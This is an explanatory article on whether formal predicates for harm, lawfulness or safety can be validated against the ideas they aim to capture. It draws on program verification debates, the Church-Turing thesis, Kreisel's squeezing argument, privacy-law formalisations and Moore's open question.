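# Can a formal definition of ethics, law or human values be checked against what it is meant to capture?

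## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what it leaves open

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a computer program or other system meets a precisely written requirement. The idea is about as old as the programmable computer. McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) credits Alan Turing and John von Neumann with early proofs of small programs, Turing's in 1948, using a method that Robert Floyd later generalized. Engineers have since proved properties of compilers, operating systems and hardware.

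Proof-checking software works on any rule that can be written as a formula, and researchers have tried it on moral philosophy and statutes. Some now propose to use it to prove AI systems safe. Each of these projects needs a formula that defines a term such as "permissible", "lawful" or "safe". A computer can check that a system satisfies the formula, but this doesn't show that the formula captures what the term means. Logicians, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how far anyone can settle that second question.

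### Predicates, proofs and the trusted base

A formal predicate is a formula, in a logic or a proof language, that is true or false of each case. For example, "x is greater than 3" is true of 5 and false of 2. The target notion is the informal idea that a predicate's author wants it to capture. People worry about a gap between the predicate and the target notion for Lawful(x), but not for "x is greater than 3".

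An invented example shows where the gap opens. A city hires contractors to dig up roads, fell trees and knock down walls, and it pays a bonus for every job that harmed nobody. For each finished job the city keeps a list of the people whom the job affected. Next to each name stands a yes or no for consent and a number for injury, which comes from a clinic's form. A programmer writes this definition:

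*NoHarm(a) holds if, for every person p on the list for job a, either p consented to a or p's recorded injury from a is 0.*

She then writes a program that signs off jobs, and she wants to prove that every job it signs off satisfies NoHarm. That statement, together with its definitions and any assumptions, is the specification.

The program goes down the list and refuses the job as soon as it reaches someone who neither consented nor has a 0. The proof starts with an empty list, where NoHarm holds because nobody on it can fail the check. If NoHarm holds for the names so far and the next person also passes, it holds for the longer list. It therefore holds for every job the program accepts, however long the list.

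A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of an argument like this against fixed rules of inference. Even obvious steps need justification. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods* gives the example of a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c. Whoever writes the proof has to prove this equation, take it from a library where somebody else has proved it, or assume it, which Wayne calls dangerous.

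The equation (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) can fail in the programming language C++. Let M be the largest whole number that a variable can hold. Then (−1 + M) + 1 equals M, but −1 + (M + 1) has no defined value, because M + 1 is too large for the variable. Someone who assumes the equation can therefore prove a C++ program correct even though it is broken.

An assumption of this sort belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what its author intended. The part that checks proofs can be small. Lean and Isabelle pass every proof through a kernel, a core program that applies a short list of rules. For the city, the trusted base also includes the definition of NoHarm, the wording of the theorem, whatever the programmer assumed without proof, the compiler, and the machine that runs the finished program.

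### What the city knows once the proof goes through

If the kernel accepts the proof, the city knows that every job the program signs off satisfies NoHarm, given the lists the program received. Showing that a system or an argument satisfies a formal statement is called verification.

The city does not yet know whether the lists match the facts. A clerk may have left out a neighbour, or the clinic may have typed 0 for a broken wrist. The proof cannot reveal such errors, so the remedy is an ordinary audit of the records.

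Even with perfect records, the city does not know whether NoHarm captures what it meant by harming nobody. Validation means showing that it does. Wayne distinguishes this from verification with the example of a programmer who proves that some code sorts a list when the customer wanted something else. Wayne considers it a harder problem that people think of their requirements in human terms and often do not know what they want the specification to be. A person can explain the difference between a park and a bird by pointing at pictures, but a formula also has to cover cases that nobody has pictured.

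A wrong record is easy to confuse with a wrong predicate, and telling them apart usually depends on a sentence outside the proof. Zave and Nelson (2023), in *No More Garbage In*, call such a sentence a designation, an informal description that ties a formal term to the real world. In their example, a formal model of baking requires a layer cake to have more than one layer, and a comment explains a layer as a distinct horizontal stratum within the cake. They call this a bad designation, presumably because a reader could count the icing as a layer. Their better version asks for a stratum *of cake* within the whole pastry, which changes what the formula means without changing the formula.

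Injury in NoHarm works the same way. Suppose the designation is "the total on the clinic's form", and the form has boxes only for cuts, burns and fractures. A woman who coughs for a month after breathing in demolition dust scores 0. An audit would find no error, because the clinic filled in the form correctly. The mistake was using that form to measure injury, and only validation could find it.

### The empty list

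If the list for a job is empty, NoHarm holds, however many people the job hurt. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, meaning that it is true only because nothing meets a condition in it, which here is being a person on the list.

A better logic would still let an empty list pass, because a claim about every member of a list is false only if some member breaks it, and an empty list has no members. The rule also lets people split a list in two, check the parts separately, and get the same verdict as for the whole list. If one part is empty, this works only if the empty part passes. The proof about the city's program starts from the empty list and builds up to longer ones.

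A contractor who never files a list collects the bonus on every job, and the theorem stays true, because NoHarm has the same value whether a job affected nobody or nobody checked.

A whole specification can also become vacuous. If the programmer's assumptions contradict each other, no situation can satisfy them all, and any conclusion follows from them. Zave and Nelson therefore require a proof that the specification is consistent with the assumptions made about the world. That proof catches contradictions but not the empty list, which contradicts nothing, so reviewers have to look for this kind of vacuity separately.

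### Two ways to be wrong

The formula also counts only recorded injuries as harm. Most people would say that a crew harms a baker by closing the street for two months and ruining the bakery, or harms a tenant by welding a gate shut with the tenant behind it, but the formula counts neither case because no injury is recorded.

In both cases NoHarm accepts something that the target notion rejects. The opposite error is to reject something that the notion accepts. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, illustrates both errors with a contract to buy a refrigerator. The contract requires an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, power use of at most 200 watts, a cost below $100 and half a cubic metre of space. A cool plastic bag might meet those terms, and so might a machine that flings projectiles when the door opens. A good refrigerator breaks the terms if its owner puts a running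 toaster inside or unplugs it. Smith argues that a contract between people works because common sense fills in the many conditions nobody wrote down, and that a formal specification has no such help.

NoHarm makes both errors:

| Finished job | NoHarm | Did it harm anyone, in the ordinary sense? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew repaints a bridge; two residents are on the list, both with injury 0 and no other loss | holds | no | correct |
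| A falling branch breaks the arm of a passer-by who had not consented | fails | yes | correct |
| A street closure ruins a bakery; the baker's injury is 0 | holds | yes | wrongly accepted |
| A crew welds a gate shut with a tenant behind it; her injury is 0 | holds | yes | wrongly accepted |
| Dust makes a whole block ill; nobody fills in the list | holds, vacuously | yes | wrongly accepted |
| A worker drags an unconscious cyclist from under a collapsing wall and breaks her wrist | fails | no, on most accounts | wrongly rejected |

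The cyclist did not consent and has a recorded injury, so under the formula the man who saved her also harmed her. Some people would say that he did harm her, though for a good reason. The table can show that the formula is wrong only if someone first judges what counts as harm, and people can dispute that judgement in a way they cannot dispute the formula's result.

Fixing one kind of error tends to produce the other. If the programmer requires the list not to be empty, the contractor who files nothing loses his bonus, but so does the honest crew that painted a shed in a deserted depot and affected nobody. Which mistake matters more depends on what the city does with the result. A wrong acceptance costs the city a bonus and may leave a victim without notice. If the city used the same predicate to fine contractors, wrong rejections would be the greater worry.

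Correcting a specification once is not always enough, even when the idea it is meant to capture has nothing to do with ethics. Smith imagines a program meant to split a number C into two factors. The specification requires it to produce A and B such that A × B = C, and the programmer has a valid proof that the program meets it. She tries the program on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. She amends the specification to rule out 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies the new version.

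### Why a second proof does not settle the matter

Suppose the city wants to prove that NoHarm means the right thing. Its lawyer distrusts the injury scores and writes a second predicate, NoLoss, which holds of a job if nobody on the list is worse off afterwards on a scale that covers health, money and freedom of movement. The city can use a proof assistant to check whether NoHarm and NoLoss agree on every possible job. The baker's case shows that they don't, which is useful to know.

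Suppose that after some revisions the two predicates agree, and the kernel accepts a proof of this. NoHarm is then right exactly if NoLoss is right, but somebody still has to ask whether the lawyer's scale captures what people mean by being worse off. Adding a third formula would only raise the same question about that formula. A proof relates formulas to other formulas, so at some point a person has to compare a formula with an idea that nobody has formalized.

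In a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979), Joshua Turner argued that a software verifier needs a machine-readable specification, and that writing one is itself a kind of programming, with the usual mistakes. The verifier can then show only that the program and its specification do the same thing, not that either does what the people who asked for the system had in mind.

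Agreement between two formulas still has some value if different people wrote them without seeing each other's work, since they are less likely to have made the same mistake. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proving a program fits its specification has value only if the two have independent origins. They doubted that real projects could meet this condition, because when a program fails during design, engineers change it based on the specification, or change the specification based on the failure. After a few rounds, the two agree partly because engineers adjusted them to agree.

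### The dispute over program verification

Turner contributed to the letters replying to De Millo and his colleagues, whose paper began a decade of argument about what proofs of programs are good for. The paper opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He imagines someone offering him a precise definition to replace his vague feeling for logical correctness, and asks, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

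Most of the paper is about how people come to believe a proof. Mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have listened to the proof, retold it in their own terms, generalised it and used it elsewhere. The three argued that nobody would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so such verifications could never be believed and program verification would fail.

This prediction has not held up. Wayne points to CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof, and to IronFleet, a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years. That is about four lines a day, which is slow and expensive but not impossible. W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist who believed in verification, had already explained in a 1979 letter to Communications of the ACM why unreadable proofs need not matter: nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces either, because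 people trust the compiler. Trust in a proof checker has a fairly solid basis if its kernel is small. People then don't need to read the proof, but they still have to read the definitions in the specification, which can be very long. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French National Railroad, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

Their paper contains a second, one-paragraph objection that has held up much better. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. They said they were distressed that anyone found this controversial. Maurer, their most thorough critic, did not dispute it. He replied that there are two kinds of software correctness, "only one of which can be proved". The first is whether a program satisfies its specification, and the second is whether the specification is what the users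 wanted. He added that in practice mistakes of the second kind usually outnumber the first. He expected a verified program to go wrong in the way a workforce does when it obeys every rule slavishly. For example, it might send out a cheque for $0.00 because no rule prohibited it.

Richard Hill, another correspondent, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 per cent of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Of that time, emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17 per cent, while enhancements requested by users took 40 per cent. Hill read this as evidence that misspecification costs more than bugs. The figures fit his reading but don't establish it, because users also request changes when the original specification was fine and their needs have since changed.

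In a paper for a conference of physicians on nuclear war, Smith described a case with higher stakes. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. People at a hastily called meeting judged an attack unlikely and did nothing. Smith argues that a proof of the software would not have helped, because the program worked as designed and the design did not account for the moon.

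He argued that a computer acts on a model of the world, and that a proof compares a program with a specification based on the same model. The proof does not check whether the model matches the world, and neither do simulations, since they also run inside the model. He wanted his colleagues to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He granted that trying to construct a proof often reveals mistakes, because it forces people to spell the model out.

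The philosopher Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but that programs are causal models of those structures that run on physical machines, and no deduction can guarantee how a physical thing will behave. In *Editorial Process Verification* (Communications of the ACM, March 1989), ten researchers, including Nancy Leveson, called this a straw man. They wrote that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware and that the technical literature carefully described the limits of proofs. Fetzer replied that C. A. R. Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had claimed something close to such a guarantee.

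Paulson (2025), who created Isabelle, argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary, which seems about right. Fetzer's argument also has little to do with whether a definition captures what it is meant to capture. It would apply in full even if the predicate were perfect, and NoHarm would be a poor definition of harmlessness even on a machine that never failed.

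One reply to Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible does bear on meaning. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, observes that verifying a program means comparing it with some specification. If that specification is logically equivalent to "true", the proof takes a single inference. Verification is therefore possible for any program, but with such a specification it guarantees nothing about the program.

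Leslie Lamport's 1979 *Letter to the Editor* compared an unproved program to a conjecture. He later commented that De Millo and his co-authors had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions from them. He thought they had presented the choice as one between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything of it, though he conceded that there were quite a few such enthusiasts. The two camps never disagreed much about what a proof leaves open. Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, wrote in a much later column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

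## The view that a formal definition can be shown to match an informal idea

J. Barkley Rosser asked how anyone would show that a precise definition and a vague feeling are the same. Logicians have come close to showing this at least twice, for the idea of calculating by rule and for the idea of a valid argument. Anyone who wants a formal definition that matches the informal idea of "safe" or "lawful" hopes to repeat one of these successes, so it matters how they came about.

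### Calculating by rule

When Turing wrote his 1936 paper, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the idea of working by rule, which logicians call an effective method. Such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions that give the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A person could follow them with only paper and pencil, and without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. The description is informal because it doesn't define insight.

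Alonzo Church proposed formally defining the functions that a person can calculate by an effective method as those whose values can be obtained by a certain process of repeated substitution. Turing, working independently, proposed the functions that a simple imaginary machine can compute. The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, and it reads, writes and erases symbols according to a finite table of instructions. According to the Church-Turing thesis, such a machine can compute every function that a person can calculate by an effective method.

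It is easy to show that a person could compute anything a Turing machine can. The machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions, so a patient clerk could carry them out by hand. The logician Elliott Mendelson called this argument "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics". A proof assistant could not check it, because the informal idea of computing by hand is not a formula. But the argument still refutes the claim that nobody can prove a connection between a formal definition and an informal idea.

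The thesis itself is harder to show. One of several arguments for it is that very different definitions turned out to agree. Turing proved his definition equivalent to Church's soon after he heard of it, and later definitions by Emil Post, A. A. Markov and others picked out the same functions. Church and Turing had worked separately, so their definitions had the independent origins that De Millo and colleagues thought real software projects would lack. The logician Georg Kreisel was unimpressed, and asked what rules out a systematic error common to all the definitions. Mendelson also allowed that they might all define something related, but not identical, to effective calculation.

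In about ninety years, nobody has found an accepted counterexample to Church's thesis, which says that the recursive functions are exactly those a person can calculate by rule. László Kalmár questioned the thesis in 1959, Mendelson answered him in 1963, and logicians still accept it. The lack of a counterexample is stronger evidence if people would recognise one, and they did recognise a counterexample to an earlier, narrower definition. Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions in 1923, and for a few years someone might have hoped that they included everything calculable. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rule but that is not primitive recursive.

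Turing also argued directly from what a human computer does. She can tell apart only finitely many symbols and take in only a limited number of squares of paper at once. When she looks elsewhere, her eye moves at most a fixed distance. What she does next depends on the symbols she sees and her state of mind, and only finitely many such states matter. Everything she does breaks down into steps that change at most one symbol. Turing then described a machine that matches her feature by feature, with one internal setting for each of her states of mind. An ordinary Turing machine can imitate that machine by reading and moving one square at a time, so it can calculate whatever she can.

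This argument seems to have convinced Kurt Gödel, who had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". But it proves the thesis only for someone who accepts the list of features, and Gödel later doubted that the number of relevant states of mind must be finite. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich proved what they called Church's thesis from four axioms about computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a proof convinces only people who already think the axioms describe effective calculation correctly, which is the same kind of claim as the thesis.

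Turing wrote that all arguments for his thesis are at bottom appeals to intuition, and he described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". Post complained that Church had passed off a hypothesis as a definition, and that this hid the need to keep testing it. Nobody has proved the thesis, but it is about as secure as an unproved claim can be, because independent definitions agree, a long search has found no counterexamples, and an analysis persuaded a sceptic.

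### Kreisel's squeezing argument

For the idea of a valid argument, Kreisel offered something closer to a proof. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, trace it through four of his works of the 1960s. The logician Peter Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives a version that is easier to follow. (He is not the Smith of the refrigerator contract.)

Informally, an argument is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false, however we reinterpret its words, apart from logical words such as "all", "some" and "not". "All dogs bark, and Rex is a dog, so Rex barks" is valid. "Some dogs bark, and Rex is a dog, so Rex barks" is not, as we can show by reinterpreting it to be about numbers. Let "dog" mean an even number, let "barks" mean divisible by 4, and let Rex be the number 6. The premises are true and the conclusion is false. Logicians call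 such a reinterpretation a countermodel.

Kreisel's argument applies to first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about all or some individual things. It sets the informal idea between two formal predicates. Provable(*a*) holds if someone can derive the conclusion of argument *a* from its premises by the rules in a logic textbook. NoCountermodel(*a*) holds if *a* has no countermodel among the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The argument then runs as follows:

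1. If Provable(*a*), then *a* is valid. Each textbook rule leads only from truths to truths, so a chain of them does too. Logicians accept the rules mainly for this reason.
2. If *a* is valid, then NoCountermodel(*a*). People may be unsure which reinterpretations count, but those about ordinary numbers surely do.
3. If NoCountermodel(*a*), then Provable(*a*). This is a theorem, which follows from the usual proof that first-order logic is complete, a result that Gödel obtained in 1929.

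Every provable argument is valid in the informal sense, every valid argument lacks a countermodel, and every argument that lacks a countermodel is provable. The informal idea of validity therefore covers exactly the same arguments as the two formal predicates, being provable and lacking a countermodel.

Only step 3 is a relation between formulas. Steps 1 and 2 still require a person to compare a formula with an idea, but each requires agreement in only one direction, on a point that hardly any classical logician would dispute. Together with the theorem, these two agreements establish the full match.

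The textbook definition of validity considers only structures whose objects form a set. Some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too big to be sets, so an argument might conceivably hold in every set-sized structure and fail in a larger one. The squeezing argument also rules this out, because any argument that holds in every set-sized structure is provable, and a provable argument holds in structures of any size. Dean and Kurokawa doubt that Kreisel had only size in mind, since mathematicians were using the idea of validity long before anyone distinguished sets from larger collections.

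Peter Smith thinks people often claim too much for Kreisel's argument, and gives the philosopher Hartry Field as an example. People disagree about whether "The cup contains some water, so it contains some H2O molecules" is valid. They also disagree about whether a contradiction validly implies every other statement, or whether the premises have to be relevant to the conclusion. The everyday idea of validity doesn't settle these questions. Kreisel's argument starts only after someone has settled them, by letting "water" change its meaning and by ignoring relevance. It shows that this sharpened idea, which is still informal, has exact boundaries, but not that everyone meant the sharpened idea all along.

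Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes use Aristotle's syllogistic as an example of how one logic can have several rival mathematical accounts of what its sentences are about. Without a way to choose between them, they argue, it is less clear that a squeezing argument shows that formal validity matches informal validity.

In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Peter Smith tries the same method on calculation by rule. The sufficient condition is easy, because anyone can see that a Turing machine's program gives a person rules to follow. He finds the necessary condition much harder, because it has to be loose enough that nobody can dispute it but tight enough for the final theorem to be true. He argues that Turing's list of features is too strict, because people doing sums by hand insert extra sheets and throw old ones away, while Turing's tape keeps a fixed shape.

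### The same method on careful driving

That combination is very hard to find for a normative idea. For example, an imaginary town records 100 car journeys past a school and wants to know in which ones the driver drove safely. It writes two predicates.

*ClearlySafe(j) holds if the driver was sober and watched the road throughout, the car never went above 20 km/h, and it stopped for everyone who was waiting to cross.*

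*NotClearlyUnsafe(j) holds if the driver was sober and the car never went above 90 km/h.*

The speed limit is 50. The town considers adding "the car hit nobody" to the second predicate but decides against it, because a careful driver can hit a child who runs out from behind a van. The first predicate is meant only as a sufficient condition for safe driving and the second only as a necessary one. Predicates meant as just one or the other are called one-sided.

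ClearlySafe logically implies NotClearlyUnsafe. Of the 100 journeys, 34 satisfy both, 5 satisfy neither, and 61 satisfy only NotClearlyUnsafe. To complete a squeezing argument, the town would need to prove that every journey that satisfies NotClearlyUnsafe also satisfies ClearlySafe. This can't be proved, because a journey by a sober driver at 30 km/h is a counterexample.

Perhaps the town chose its bounds badly. It shows the 61 journeys to a panel of residents, who agree on 40 of them. For example, they all think it is safe to drive past a closed school at 30 km/h on a dry Sunday, and unsafe to drive past at 85 km/h as the children come out. The town adjusts both predicates to fit these judgments.

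| ClearlySafe | NotClearlyUnsafe | Journeys before the panel | Journeys after the panel | What the town does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 34 | 66 | accepts |
| fails | holds | 61 | 21 | refers to a person |
| fails | fails | 5 | 13 | rejects |

The panel splits over the last 21 journeys. In one, a driver kept to 45 km/h, within the limit, while children crowded the pavement. In another, a nurse drove at 65 on an empty road at four in the morning because her ward had called her in. The residents know the facts of these journeys but disagree about what a driver owes to other people. If the town moves its bounds any further, it takes a side in that disagreement. Next year it could also face a journey that nobody on the panel had imagined. Philosophers of law call this difficulty open texture.

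In logic, a theorem settled the middle cases. Nobody has a similar theorem about driving, or any reason to expect one. Peter Smith makes the same point with the word "tall". Every man over seven foot is tall and no man under five foot is, but those facts don't determine where tallness begins.

The two predicates are still useful. After the panel, a computer can settle 79 journeys and a person has to look at only 21. If the maker of a self-driving car proved that it always satisfies ClearlySafe, that would be evidence that the car drives safely. A proof that it always satisfies NotClearlyUnsafe would be almost no evidence of safety, but a single failure to satisfy it would be enough to reject the car.

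One-sided predicates are also easier to validate. A reviewer of ClearlySafe looks only for unsafe journeys that satisfy it. If the predicate misses some safe journeys, the town needs more human review, but this isn't an error. The city's NoHarm formula fails in both roles, because it accepts the ruined bakery and, on most accounts, wrongly rejects the cyclist's rescuer.

### One-sided predicates in privacy law

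Lawyers and computer scientists have used this approach on real laws, including the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which protects the education records of American students. Schools and researchers want to publish statistics from these records, but the law gives little guidance about statistics. In *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*, Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018) asked whether a technique called differential privacy is enough to comply with FERPA.

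Differential privacy is a condition on a program that publishes results from a database, usually with some random noise added. Changing any one person's record may change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number that the publisher chooses. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns very little about what any one person's record says. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the condition guarantees almost nothing.

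Nissim and colleagues modeled FERPA's privacy requirement as a cryptographic game in which an attacker sees the published results and tries to learn protected information about a student. They compared the attacker's success with a baseline. Where the law was ambiguous, they made the worst-case assumption so that their formal requirement would be hard to meet. They then proved that differential privacy meets this requirement, and concluded that differential privacy satisfies "a large class of reasonable interpretations" of the law.

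With this approach, lawyers can disagree about the right reading of FERPA as long as they agree that no reasonable reading is stricter than the formal requirement. That is still a legal judgement, and a court could disagree with it, but it is a smaller one than deciding which reading is right. The claim is only that differential privacy is sufficient. The article says other techniques may be sufficient too, so a school doesn't break the law merely by not using differential privacy.

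The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't restrict anonymous data. One of its recitals, which are explanatory remarks, mentions "singling out" as a way to identify a person, so data that let someone single a person out are not anonymous. In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) therefore looked for a necessary condition for anonymising data, meaning one that every method must meet.

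Cohen and Nissim say that an attacker isolates someone if he finds a description that fits exactly one person in the original data. No method of publishing data can prevent this entirely. If the data covers 365 random people and an attacker guesses "born on 15 March" without looking at anything published, the chance that exactly one of them fits is 365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364, or about 37 per cent. An attacker who guesses "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and plays the piano professionally" would almost never succeed by luck, so if he succeeds one time in ten, the published data must have helped him. Cohen and Nissim therefore say that an attacker *predicate singles out* a person if he isolates someone much more often than luck would allow for a description that specific. A method is secure if it gives no attacker this ability.

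They proved that differential privacy is secure in this sense and that k-anonymity, another popular technique, is not. K-anonymity blurs the details in a table until each combination of published details fits at least k people. Suppose k is 10 and the table contains ten people who share a long and specific description. The attacker takes that description and adds a condition that each person meets with probability one in ten. The chance that exactly one of the ten meets it is (9/10)^9, or about 39 per cent, and it approaches 37 per cent as k grows. A description this specific would hardly ever isolate anyone by luck. The proof about k-anonymity needs mild assumptions about the data and the blurring method, because the attack works only if the published groups are specific enough.

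They also proved that their condition would be a bad sufficient one. A program that publishes one exact count is secure, but a large enough collection of such counts can let an attacker isolate someone almost every time. They also constructed two programs that are each secure but together reveal a whole record, because one publishes an encryption key and the other publishes the record encrypted with it. These results don't undermine the condition if it is meant only to be necessary.

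The results contradict the official guidance. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities, had concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not" pose that risk. Cohen and Nissim acknowledge that this disagreement might make people doubt their model. They answer that limiting the scope of their definition makes it easier to satisfy. For example, it covers only randomly sampled data and an attacker who knows nothing beyond what the program published. A technique that claims to protect people from all attackers must at least protect them from these weak ones.

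That defence works for the choices it covers, but another choice makes the condition stricter. This is risky because a necessary condition that is too strict can rule out methods the law allows. Cohen and Nissim count any description, however complex or odd, whereas the recital refers to "means reasonably likely to be used". A regulator could say that nobody identifies a person by an arbitrary one-in-ten condition on a record. Cohen and Nissim support their choice with earlier guidance that a person can be singled out by many innocuous traits as well as by a name. Whether k-anonymity fails the law as well as the formula depends on this argument, which is reasonable but not a proof.

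Cryptographers often formally define a ballot as secret if an observer can't tell whether two honest voters have swapped their votes. *Alpha-Beta Privacy* asks whether this definition captures all the violations that people would recognise, and only those. It concludes that some gap between intuition and mathematics is unavoidable, and that simpler definitions deserve more confidence.

### Replacing the idea

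The town could easily close its gap by declaring that a safe journey is one that stays under 50 km/h. This would give people an exact idea to use in place of a vague one, though it would not discover where safe driving ends. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that science and philosophy often need this sort of replacement, which he called explication. In a 1950 passage that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, he describes it as the transformation of an inexact, prescientific concept into a new exact one.

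Carnap held that the new concept in an explication should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. A fruitful concept leads to useful general results, as temperature did when physicists used it in place of "warm" and "cold". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity keeps the new concept relevant to the old one, while the other standards make the replacement worth having. Simplicity decides only between candidates that do well on everything else. Similarity doesn't have to be complete, so an explication can succeed even if the two concepts disagree about some cases, whereas validation would count those disagreements as errors.

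P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject, because an exact substitute for an ordinary idea doesn't answer the question of someone puzzled by the ordinary idea. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes, but that some jobs need a special tool. *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* describes a later revival of explication led by Patrick Maher, who defended the method against Strawson. Brun (2015) also defends it, as a way of re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes.

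Carnap's reply is good if the user is free to choose the tool. A physicist who prefers temperature to warmth takes nothing away from anyone. Strawson's objection is much stronger when other people depend on the old word. If the baker asks the city whether it harmed her, and the city answers that NoHarm holds and is exact, simple and fruitful for comparing contractors, all of that could be true without answering her question. A legislature can replace "safe" with "under 50 km/h" for issuing fines because it has the authority to decide what drivers will be fined for. A programmer who encodes an existing law has no such authority, and if she replaces one of its terms, she has changed the law.

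### Definitions that survive optimisation

A replacement that is similar enough for ordinary cases can fail badly once people have a reason to look for unusual ones, as the city's contractors have with the empty list. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), calls a definition that doesn't fail in this way the "True Name" of an idea. It is a mathematical formulation precise enough that it still matches the idea when someone optimises hard for it.

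Secrecy is a good example. Suppose that a secret number X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a machine publishes Y, which is X squared. The correlation between X and Y is zero, so an engineer who defines "no leak" as "no correlation" will approve the machine. But anyone who sees Y = 0 knows that X is 0. A better definition uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is about 0.92 bits, out of the secret's 1.58 bits. If the mutual information is zero, there is a theorem that no strategy for guessing X can gain anything from seeing Y, so even an optimiser cannot find one that does.

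Even this definition covers only what the engineer applied it to. If the machine takes longer to answer when X is 0, an observer with a stopwatch learns the secret even though Y reveals nothing. The error is in the designation rather than the mathematics, as it was with the clinic's form.

If someone proposed a predicate as the True Name of safety, critics could offer a reward for anything that satisfies it but is plainly unsafe. One such example would refute the proposal. If nobody found one, that would support the proposal only to the extent that the search was thorough, and a search by people is weak evidence of what a much more capable optimiser would find.

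The test also needs judges who agree on what counts as a success. Ackermann's function settled the matter in 1928 because any logician could check that a person can calculate it. If a critic brought the town the nurse's journey, the panel would split evenly on whether it was a counterexample. A theorem that covers every attacker doesn't remove this difficulty, because it needs a definition of what the attacker is trying to do. Cohen and Nissim's definition of security covers every attacker who sees only the published data, but they disagree with the Working Party about what singling someone out means.

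## The view that ethical and legal ideas escape any fixed formula

The town's panel never agreed about the nurse who drove at 65 on an empty road. Some philosophers and lawyers think that neither more time nor a cleverer formula would have helped, because no fixed formula can reproduce the way words such as "good", "harm" and "vehicle" work. They give very different reasons, some much better than others.

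### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for definitions of "good". Suppose someone defines it as "pleasant". A person who understands both words can agree that an evening was pleasant and still wonder whether it was good, but she can't wonder whether the pleasant evening was pleasant. Moore concluded that the two words don't mean the same thing, and he expected the same result for any other natural property.

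Moore's test applies to formulas too. When a job satisfies NoHarm, a city official can still ask whether it harmed anyone, and with that formula she would be wise to ask. But her question would also make sense if philosophers had worked for years on the definition and no one knew of a counterexample. Both definitions fail the test, so it can't help anyone tell a careful definition from a crude one.

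Many philosophers also think that the test shows less than Moore believed. Someone in 1750 could know what "water" meant without knowing that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth*, explains that Richard Boyd's moral realism relies on definitions like "water is H2O", which people discover by investigating the world, not by reflecting on the word. If moral words have such definitions, a formula for "good" could be correct even if every reviewer thinks its correctness is an open question. The evidence for the formula would then have to come from investigating the world, as it did in chemistry.

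Chemists could investigate water because people already used the word "water" for whatever filled their lakes, and that was H2O. A moral realist needs a similar connection between "right" and some property. A blog post also called *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example that "right" might refer to whatever property causally regulates how people praise and blame. On this account, if people praise acts because those acts maximise happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.

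Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles for new wave moral semantics*, attacked this idea by adapting Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. When a Twin Earther points at a lake and calls it "water", he speaks truly, because his word refers to XYZ. A visitor from Earth who says "that isn't water" also speaks truly. Once they learn the chemistry, they have nothing left to argue about.

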